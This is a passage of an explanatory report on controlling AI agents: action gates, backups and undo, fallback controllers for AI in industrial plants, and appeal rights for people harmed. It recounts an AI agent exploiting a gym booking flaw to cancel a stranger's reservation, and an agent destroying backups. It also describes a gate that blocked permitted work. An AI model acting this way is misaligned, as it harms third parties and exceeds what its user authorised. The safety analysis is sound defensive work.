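An attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those runs to a particular action. The guard would have paused that action in all 29. A simpler rule that paused every action that writes something, and no action that only reads, would have paused it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

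The 11 extra catches all came from treating a web request as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same number as the simpler rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence for watching outgoing data than for the five classes. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the action or what the agent would have tried next.

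Blocking actions that can't be undone can also make an agent less useful. Kang and colleagues built a gate that refused any action for which it couldn't find a good enough way to reverse it. They tested six models on three kinds of customer service, and average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four of the six models did better on airline bookings, but the largest open-weight model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure task completion, not how much harm the gate prevented. They suggest that an operator should send irreversible actions to a reviewer, as described earlier, instead of refusing them all.

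### Why undo fails

**The backup is within the agent's reach.** PocketOS lost its newest backups this way. An operator should keep at least one copy that none of the agent's credentials can change or delete. One way is to have a backup service collect copies from the database using its own account, which the agent can't access.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies the same principle to single actions. Before a destructive action, a trusted program saves the current state. The program runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, so a hijacked agent can't switch it off.

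Keeping backups separate does not stop bad data from being copied into them. If an agent corrupts records on 1 March and staff notice on 10 March, the last week of daily backups will contain only the corrupted records. Keeping one backup a month for a year would solve this cheaply, though staff would have to re-enter or recover everything that changed since the last good copy.

Restoring an old version of a file can erase later work unrelated to the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change a different paragraph, and then restored the original, which erased the other person's work every time. A method that compared the saved, current and agent-edited versions removed only the agent's change. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

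Databases and version histories had similar problems. In one test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, so a simple check would have reported success even though the row was gone. In another test, a command to undo the latest change to a project removed a colleague's change and left the agent's in place. An undo tool should check whether anyone has changed the data since the agent did.

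An error can also spread through an agent's memory. Li and colleagues describe a support agent that records an order as eligible for a refund because a lookup tool gave it a wrong result. A summary in the customer's profile repeats the claim. If staff correct only the first record, the summary may lead to another wrong refund.

The system stores links between each record and the records it came from. When someone withdraws a source record, the system follows the links, withdraws conclusions that depended on it and marks summaries for rebuilding. For any action that followed from the error, it logs either a compensating action the operator still has to take or an effect that nobody can reverse. It cannot trace links that nobody recorded, and it does not carry out the compensating actions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also recommends that recovery cover everything derived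 from a bad record. It adds that a successful check covers only the places someone looked.

*Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving each task an identifier that every tool and service would record. If a task went wrong, software could find all its changes, restore snapshots where they exist and run compensating actions elsewhere. The identifiers would also help separate one agent's changes from another's. The scheme is still a proposal, and it would need every service the agent uses to cooperate.

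An operator can restore its own records, but it can't make a customer forget an email, force a stranger to return money, or undo an injury caused by a machine. For effects like these, it has to rely on delays and approval beforehand, or on compensation afterwards.

**An undo that nobody has tested may not fully work.** Waghmare and Sufi examined a documented way to reverse a saved change in Git, a common version-control system. It usually worked, but if the project was in the middle of merging two versions, it restored the files and lost the record that a merge was under way. They had rated the action as restorable in their draft.

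A full restore has many more parts that can fail. Suppose it needs a complete backup, a working decryption key, enough storage and an employee who knows the procedure. If each is available 95% of the time and the four are independent, the restore will work only about 81% of the time. Operators can find such problems by regularly restoring a backup to a spare machine, comparing recent records with the live system and timing the process. These tests have to be specific. For example, when Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

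### Does undo make people careless?

People may check an agent's work less carefully if they believe they can reverse any mistake. Codex's approval classifier seems to apply less scrutiny to some poorly authorised actions when they can be reversed. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Waghmare and Sufi measured whether people do the same.

The expected-loss formula can be used to calculate how much carelessness an undo can offset. In the earlier example, checks stopped eight of ten harmful calls, and the other two together cost $10,000 without any undo. Suppose the operator adds an undo that recovers 90% of losses, and staff respond by no longer checking. All ten harmful calls get through, but the remaining loss is $5,000, so the operator is still better off. If the undo actually recovers only 50%, the loss is $25,000, and the staff's false sense of security has left the operator much worse off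 than with checks and no undo.

Some boldness is useful, and Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage that undo lets an agent try ambitious repairs. But a mistake still affects customers until it is reversed. In one of their examples, a failed repair doubled a service's severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo brought it back to 15.

An operator can reasonably relax approval for an action after staff have tested undoing it under realistic conditions, including changes by other people. For compensable actions, an approved budget, as Waghmare and Sufi suggest, also limits carelessness. The operator might let the travel agent book and cancel freely until its cancellation fees reach $200 in a month, then require an employee to approve each booking.

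## Direct control of critical systems

An agent that controls a pump changes the physical world, so its mistakes can be harder to undo than those of a refund agent, which changes records. The operator of a refund agent can restore or repay most of what it gets wrong. If a pump agent overfills a tank of acid, staff can return the software to its earlier state in a minute, but they will still have to clean up the spill.

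Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and valves. The definition in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also covers systems that manage buildings, control fires and lock doors. CISA wrote this guidance with eight other agencies for the operators of critical infrastructure.

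### How a plant differs from an office

A fault in operational technology (OT) can injure members of the public, for example if it affects a dam, a wastewater works or a set of traffic signals. Timing is also much stricter. A 20-second wait for an agent's next tool call would go unnoticed in payroll, but a tank filling at 0.1 cubic metres per second would take in another 2 cubic metres in that time.

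Stopping an AI agent can be unsafe. Staff can pause a refund agent and deal with the queue later, but if they pause an agent that controls a cooling pump, the equipment the pump cools keeps heating up. Many plants also rely on old equipment without standard data formats, which makes it harder to give an AI system complete and correct readings.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges its computers in levels, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the business network. CISA and its co-authors use the model to show where operators use or might use AI.

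| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move equipment | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process or machine | Small models detect anomalies, balance loads or help to keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Software and screens for running one process | Models look for early signs of a fault and alert staff |
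| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including records of past measurements | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary office computing | Agents and language models improve workflows and analyse plant data |

Predictive models mostly work at levels 0 to 3, while language models mostly work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the plant has exported.

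The level indicates where a program runs but not what it can do. A model at level 3 may recommend a lower pump speed to an employee, or it may send the new speed directly to the pump. An agent on the office network can also operate equipment if it holds a credential for the plant's control software. Operators therefore need to check what each agent's credentials let it reach, as well as where it runs.

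A faulty model usually does less harm when it only gives advice than when it has direct control, because someone can reject the advice. The guidance describes a fictional plant that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. If a prediction is wrong, staff may replace a part too early, whereas a model that controlled the generator directly could damage it before anyone checked.

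An AI that only gives advice can still cause accidents. CISA and its co-authors warn that AI may give staff false information, and that people who rely on it may overlook dangers it misses. An employee who accepts every recommendation unchecked has in practice given the AI control, much like the testers who approved dangerous commands.

Some plants may acquire AI unintentionally because vendors increasingly build it into industrial devices, for instance to predict changes in a power grid's frequency. Some of these devices need an internet connection. The agencies want buyers to demand details of these AI features and the ability to turn them off.

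### The guidance of December 2025

The nine agencies are the six that wrote the May 2026 guidance on agents, plus the US Federal Bureau of Investigation and the cyber security agencies of Germany and the Netherlands. Their advice is voluntary. In its summary, the NSA (2025) tells operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Four of the recommendations directly concern control.

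The agencies advise limiting AI systems' active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, both for safety and because a problem can escalate before staff become aware of it. If the AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person steps in.

**Operators can send data out instead of letting the AI in.** An AI system with standing access to the plant network gives attackers a permanent route to the equipment. A water company can instead copy its pump readings to a separate database every minute and let the AI read them there, preferably over a link that carries data only one way. Someone who hijacks the AI can then steal readings but cannot reach the pumps. The stolen data may still help an attacker plan, so the agencies also want it protected.

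This arrangement suits AI that gives advice. AI that controls equipment has to send commands into the plant, so its operator gives up part of this protection.

**Staff should first test the AI on equipment that is not in production**, because a failed test on a live plant may cause an accident. They can begin with simulated controllers, which make testing fast, and then connect the AI to physical hardware outside the live plant. Testing on hardware can reveal delays or incompatible signals that a simulation may leave out. This adds an equipment stage to a staged rollout.

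A model may become less accurate when a plant changes its process or raw materials. Staff should decide beforehand what level of performance would require a return to non-AI control, so that they do not have to argue about it during an emergency. The older automation or manual procedure also has to work when they need it. The agencies warn that people who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so staff need regular practice.

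The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A language model can produce a plausible but false answer, and plant operators may not have time to check it.

These concerns also explain why direct control is a warning sign. In the expected-loss formula, direct control tends to lower both c, because people have less time to stop a harmful action, and r, because nobody can undo an injury. L may be very large. As with a broad credential, the operator should have a good explanation of why the AI needs this control and what will stop the AI if it fails.

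### How a fallback controller works

Because people can't approve every adjustment to a valve, engineers can pair an unproven controller with a simple, well-tested fallback controller that can take over from it. The general method is called runtime assurance, and the version that switches between two controllers is the Simplex architecture.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual sequence:

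1. The main controller, which may be an AI model or a person, proposes an action.
2. A monitor examines the proposal and the current state of the equipment.
3. If the action is safe, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup replaces or modifies it.

The monitor does not depend on how the AI reached its decision. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without verifying the AI, and they do not have to repeat that work when the AI changes. This is a large advantage over a safety record from a staged rollout, which a new model can make unreliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise presents the Simplex architecture as a way to constrain a learned controller's authority, not to make that controller fully verifiable.

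The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup, which has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that currently break no rule from states in which the system can still stay safe. A car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

### A tank that must not overflow

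Suppose an AI model controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 9 m³. The tank fills at up to 0.1 m³ per second, and the valve takes 5 seconds to close. The fallback controller can only close the valve.

In the worst case, water enters at the full rate until the valve has shut. Another 0.5 m³ can therefore enter after the order to close, and the fallback controller has to take over by:

**9 − (0.1 × 5) = 8.5 m³**

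At 8.7 m³ the tank has not yet overflowed, but if water is entering at the full rate, this valve cannot prevent a spill. A limit of 9 m³ would therefore be useless as a switching point, even though it would look reasonable in a list of rules.

The real switching point has to be lower, because the monitor needs time to notice the level and the sensor may be inaccurate. If d is the delay before the monitor notices and e is the largest amount by which the sensor might read too low, the highest safe reading is:

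**9 − flow × (5 + d) − e**

| Assumptions | Highest safe reading |
|---|---|
| Perfect sensor, no delay | 8.5 m³ |
| The monitor checks only every 2 seconds | 8.3 m³ |
| The sensor may also read 0.3 m³ too low | 8.0 m³ |
| A second inlet may also double the flow | 7.3 m³ |
| The sensor may be stuck at 6 m³ | None |

Each extra margin reduces the capacity the operator can use. At 7.3 m³, about 19% of the tank stays empty. A margin that ignored the second inlet would recover some of that space, but the AI might one day open both inlets. Hobbs and colleagues caution that safety guarantees fail when the real system differs significantly from the model they are based on.

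The operator also has to decide when the AI gets control back. In the traditional Simplex architecture, the backup keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). This is safe, but the AI's benefits are lost after a single switch. The paper's own system can switch back, and it retrains the neural controller after an unsafe proposal. If a tank's backup takes over at 8.3 m³, returning control at 8.2 m³ would be too early, because one second of full flow would trigger the backup again. Waiting until the level falls to 7 m³ would give the AI at least 13 seconds before the backup could take over again.

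### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose the engineers keep the switching point at 8.5 m³, but the sensor reads 0.3 m³ too low. When it shows 8.5 m³, the tank really holds 8.8 m³. Even if the monitor reacted at once, the level would reach 9.3 m³ before the valve closed, and 300 litres would spill.

A stuck sensor is worse. If it reads 6 m³ whatever the level, the AI keeps filling the tank and the fallback controller does not intervene. The acid can then overflow even if both programs are working correctly.

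The remedy is a second way to measure the level. A float switch, for example, rises with the liquid and can close a separate valve through its own wiring. If that valve also takes 5 seconds to close, the switch must trip by 8.5 m³. The ordinary fallback controller can act at 8.0 m³, so the float switch will rarely need to trip.

Adding a second copy of the same sensor would help less, because both copies may have the same design fault or fail in the same conditions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. Suppose two protections each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If one in ten of each protection's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, they fail together about once in 900 times.

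The protection must also be independent of the AI. If an agent can raise the switching level, update the fallback controller's software or disable the float switch, a mistake or a hidden instruction could remove the protection just before an accident. The operator should make changing the safety limits a separate permission from running the tank, and should not give that permission to the AI.

### A warning from aviation

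Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS had acted on false data. MCAS was conventional software, not AI. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface on the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified several faults in the design and required changes.

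| Original design | Change |
|---|---|
| A false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS uses two sensors and has protection against a false reading |
| MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it | It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep |
| Every command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so repeated commands added up | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough control over the nose |
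| The crew had to recognise the failure and respond correctly | Safe flight no longer depends on how quickly they carry out an emergency procedure |

The third fault is easy to repeat with an AI agent. A rule may limit each movement of a valve to 5%, but 20 permitted movements can still open it completely. On the Lion Air flight, the first to crash, MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots countered it. An operator has to limit the total effect as well as each command.

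Boeing also gave MCAS more authority during development. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the original design could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing approved a version that could move it by 2.5 degrees and activate at lower speeds. Boeing told regulators about the wider speed range several times, but an international review found that some certification documents did not describe it.

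*FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, a trade analysis by Leeham News, explains that a single sensor had seemed acceptable for MCAS because engineers had rated the system as non-hazardous. Such a rating needs a fresh review whenever a system gets more authority, because a false reading can then do more damage.

Boeing had also recorded evidence that pilots might not react in time to save the aircraft. According to its notes, pilots typically took about four seconds to react to an unwanted activation, and in one test a reaction slower than ten seconds was "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never gave these data to the FAA. A human override is a weak safeguard if it works only for the first few seconds.

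Boeing had already put a safer version of MCAS on a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation with limited force, and let pilots deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which blames management and weak oversight as well as engineering. The FAA, which the committee criticised, lists the same technical faults. MCAS was there to help pilots avoid a stall, but a protective system can cause an accident if it acts on a false reading. A fallback controller therefore also needs reliable sensors and limits on its authority. For example, closing the tank's valve by mistake may be harmless, but it could also cut off water to equipment that needs cooling.

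### Google's data-centre cooling

By August 2018, Google had given AI direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier system, developed in 2016, had only given advice. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that staff found the advice useful but disliked the work of carrying it out. The staff asked whether the company could get the same savings without that work.

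Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors in a data centre. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the settings predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits. It discarded low-confidence actions.

The AI system then checked its choice against limits that the data centre's staff had set, and the data centre's local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Staff could also take over at any time, and conventional rules would then run the cooling. The system made these transfers smoothly because a sudden change of settings could cause problems.

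Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao acknowledge giving up some possible savings by restricting the AI to a narrow range of settings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The history of MCAS suggests that this would have required new safety tests.

Google's cooling system is a good example of bounded control, but the evidence has some limits. Google reported on its own system after less than a year, and did not report how often the safeguards had to act. The local checks were separate from the AI in the cloud, but Gamble and Gao do not say whether they used separate sensors. Cooling a large building is also slow. An AI system that decides every five minutes could not run the tank, which can take in 30 m³ in that time.

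Google also tried faster learning on a different cooling task. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that an AI controller learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor within a few hours. A few hours will seldom include a heatwave or a broken fan, so the safety limits have to cover conditions that did not occur while the controller was learning.

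### Nuclear plants in 2026

American nuclear power stations are increasingly using AI as an adviser. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the company Atomic Canyon and three industry groups made an assistant available across the country's commercial fleet in August 2026. Constellation Energy, which has the largest fleet, already uses it. The assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

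Zhao, a specialist cited in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), expects that the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors. Zhao considers the risks to safety and security a reason to keep human operators.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) describes a test on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop. It then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) adds that this model simulates how physical forces interact inside the reactor.

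The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout, as the fallback principle requires. But the test depended on sending commands to the reactor remotely, through the kind of inbound connection that the nine agencies want operators to avoid. That risk may be sensible on a low-power research reactor, where the purpose is to learn, but operators of a commercial power station would need much stronger reasons to take it.

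Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that includes work on automating reactor control. An AI reactor controller needs stronger evidence that it works than a document assistant does. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) argues that a reactor controller is correct only if its actions have the right physical consequences over time, however plausible its answers are. It says current sensor readings and safety margins should be hard constraints.

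A clear explanation from the AI would not be enough either. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project reached this conclusion for uses with higher safety consequences. An explanation may help engineers find a fault afterwards, but it does not stop a bad command from moving a valve.

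### When people are too slow

Requiring a person to approve every action would make some systems more dangerous. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted three times over the radio. During the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues present this as a case of runtime assurance in which the main controller was a person.

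The tank example supports the same conclusion. If an employee takes a minute to respond to an alarm and the valve takes another 5 seconds, the alarm has to sound at 2.5 m³, when the tank is barely a quarter full. It would sound so often that people would start to ignore it. Employees also get tired, and at four in the morning they may take longer than a minute to respond.

These examples make a strong case for automation but a weaker one for AI. A float switch reacts faster than any person, without a neural network. The nine agencies advise operators to consider established technology before AI, and established technology is often at its best in fast protective actions. Justifying AI control requires a benefit that simpler automation cannot provide as well, such as Google's energy savings.

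Bounded authority answers much of the objection about speed. In advance, when they have time to think, people choose the safety limits, test the fallback controller and decide what the AI may adjust. The AI then acts within those limits without waiting for approval. The agencies' advice allows this, since they want operators to limit active control rather than ban it.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes checks during operation that kept groups of simulated F-16s apart, even when the neural networks flying them gave unsafe commands. The paper proves that the method is safe without having to verify the backup controller beforehand. However, the proof applies to the paper's model of the aircraft, and a real one may have faulty sensors or damaged controls.

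Bounded authority does not protect against a danger that nobody thought to include in the limits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an AI controller that researchers trained to manage the plasma, or superheated gas, in an experimental fusion reactor. The controller strained the machine because nobody had specified that it shouldn't run equipment at its breaking point, which a nuclear engineer would have known. The team removed some auxiliary magnetic coils from its control and retrained it, after which it managed the plasma without the strain. Removing an actuator that the AI does not need is the physical equivalent of narrowing an access token's permissions, and it can prevent harm that no one has predicted.

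The method also depends on a safe state that a simple controller can reach. For a tank, the controller can close the valve. A power grid in a storm may have no such state, since cutting off a district could protect the equipment but leave a hospital without electricity. In such cases the AI can still forecast demand and suggest options, but the operator has no simple fallback that would make direct control safe.

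## Appeals by people affected

People hurt by an agent's mistake often know about it, while the operator's staff may not. An appeal path lets them ask a human to review and correct the action. It works only if they can find out what happened and whom to tell.

### A stranger on a waiting list

In August 2026 an Australian man, whom news reports call Andrew, asked his AI agent whether it could move him from fourth to first on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person who was first. It told Andrew that the cancellation "actually went through" and that he was now third (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*).

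*Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reports that an AI agent used a flaw in a gym's booking system to book a customer, Andrew, into classes months beyond the normal limit. The agent, an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude (Jungco, 2026, *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*), later cancelled another customer's place. When Andrew asked it to put that customer back, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back" (Information Age, *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*). Restoring the place apparently required authorisation, although cancelling it had not.

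The details come largely from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and from his messages with the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate took the report seriously enough to publish a warning the next day. In it, ASD (2026) treats the case as an example of an agent achieving what the user asked for in a way the user had not approved.

The person who lost their place had no reason to know that Andrew's agent existed. If they noticed the change, they probably blamed the gym or thought they had pressed the wrong button. They could complain to the gym, but the gym had not deployed the agent, and its records may well have shown an ordinary cancellation. Andrew had deployed it, but he was a private individual with no process for handling complaints.

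The gym was the only party that dealt with both customers, so it was best placed to offer a remedy. It could have messaged anyone whose place was cancelled, with a link to restore it, and kept their old position for a day. This would help whether the cause was an agent, a thief or a bug. ASD also advises online services to authenticate their users properly, which would have prevented the cancellation.

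### One stopped payment, from notice to repair

A larger operator can build the whole appeal process in advance. Suppose a state agency uses an AI agent to check whether people still qualify for housing benefit. A supermarket mistypes one digit of a new employee's identity number, so the employee's wages appear on the record of Dana, who has no job. The agent stops Dana's weekly payment of $280.

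| What an appeal needs | What happens in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Notice | On 2 March the agency sends Dana a letter and a text message saying that it has stopped the payment and how to object |
| A reason | The letter names the supermarket, the wages and the income limit that they exceed |
| A record | The agency has saved the payroll entry, the rule the agent applied and the change it made |
| Suspension of the effect | Dana objects on 9 March, after missing one payment, and the agency restarts the payments until it has decided |
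| A reviewer with power | An official who had no part in the first decision calls the supermarket, and can overturn the decision without asking the agent's managers |
| A deadline | The official has ten working days, and if they pass without a decision, the payments continue |
| A remedy | The agency pays the missing $280 and the $40 that Dana's landlord charged for late rent, and deletes the false wages |
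| Correction of similar cases | Staff search for other payments stopped because of wages under a different name, and find 37 |

Deleting the false wages is as important as paying the $280. If they stay on Dana's record, the agent will stop the payment again at its next check.

The agency also has to give Dana a reason she can use. It might tell her, accurately, that she would still qualify if her income were $300 a week lower. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what change would have produced a different result. Because the income is not hers, this would help Dana much less than the name of the supermarket, which would let her reply that she has never worked there.

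*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale's warning that even an accurate account of how a model reached its result is not a meaningful explanation if the person affected cannot use it to contest or correct the decision.

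Restarting the payment during the review costs the agency money if its decision was right. Suppose 100 people appeal, each review takes two weeks, and 80 of the appeals succeed. If the agency continues everyone's payments, it pays a total of $11,200 to 20 people who were not entitled to it, though it may recover some of that later. If it stops them, 80 people go without a total of $44,800 that they were owed, and some may fall behind on rent. In 1970, the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state has to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, which would have protected Dana from missing even one payment.

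A blocked agent may also ask a person to let it continue, but it does so to finish its task. In Dana's case, nothing had blocked the agent, so it had no reason to ask.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws on automated decisions mostly protect people in Dana's position. They offer little to the stranger at the gym, because they apply when an organisation makes a decision about a person, and an agent can harm someone even when no one has made a decision about them.

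The strongest right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Where a national law authorises the automated decision, as it often would for a state benefit, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

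This particular right to contest a decision covers only "solely" automated ones, so a person loses it if an official really reviews the agent's proposal before the payment stops. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this gap. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which concerned credit scores, the court read "decision" broadly, so that a score can count as one if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court held that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure that produced such a result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

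The European Commission has proposed amendments to Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on a position on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The amendments were still proposals in mid-November, when Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reported criticism of their effect on workers. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

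Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a right to have the decision reversed. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must at least enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

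It is hard to tell when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date.

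Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it depends on a classification that is not yet in force, so it probably gives nobody an enforceable right before December 2027. Some people may wait longer, because the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. If Dana's agency were in the EU and already using its agent, she might have no right to an explanation under this article for almost four years.

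In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies in its memo M-25-21 of April 2025. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such uses, which include giving people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances. The definition includes actions, so it fits agents better than the European wording does, but the part on appeals refers to decisions. The memo does not bind states or private companies.

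Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, gives people rights when a larger company profiles them to help make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. They may question the result, learn the reason for it and see the data used. If the data were wrong, they can have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. These rights would suit Dana well, because her case depends on one false record, but the law does not apply to government bodies.

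| Rule | Who has to comply | What the person can get | Does it cover an agent's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Most organisations that process personal data in the EU | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Only if the action amounts to a solely automated decision about the person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use Annex III systems | An explanation | Only if the action carries out a decision about the person |
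| OMB memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Human review and a chance to appeal | Yes in its definition of high-impact AI, less clearly in its rule on appeals |
| Minnesota's privacy law | Larger companies | A reason, and a new decision if the data were wrong | Only if the action follows from profiling the person |

None of the four would have helped the gym's customer, even if the gym had been somewhere they applied. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* sets out the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, as Andrew was. Nobody had profiled the customer, and losing a place in a fitness class is hardly as significant as a legal effect.

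The main difficulty in a case like the PocketOS deletion is the lack of a decision to appeal, not the size of the harm. The deletion left people with no record of their hire-car bookings, but no one had made a decision about them. They would have to rely on their contract with the rental firm, or on general consumer and negligence law, which may produce compensation but seldom a quick correction. An operator that wants to protect people like them has to offer an appeal path voluntarily.

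### MiDAS and Robodebt

In the two best-known failures of automated decisions about benefits, a government program applied fixed rules to records, and no AI agents were involved. Both are still useful evidence about appeals, because tens of thousands of wrong decisions stood for years even though people had a formal right to object.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS make fraud findings without human review. The system searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. People who later sued said that it sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them had stopped using, gave them ten days to answer, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

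The state later reviewed the cases. About 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the system had made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had some part. In all, the state had wrongly accused more than 40,000 people. The error rate may have been lower when staff were involved because they caught many errors or because they handled clearer cases, but their review was still a poor safeguard, since almost half of those findings were wrong.

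Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, often averaging the annual figure across the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while earning nothing for the other half, averaging gave them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so it looked as though they had hidden income while unemployed. The government then left them to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

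In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

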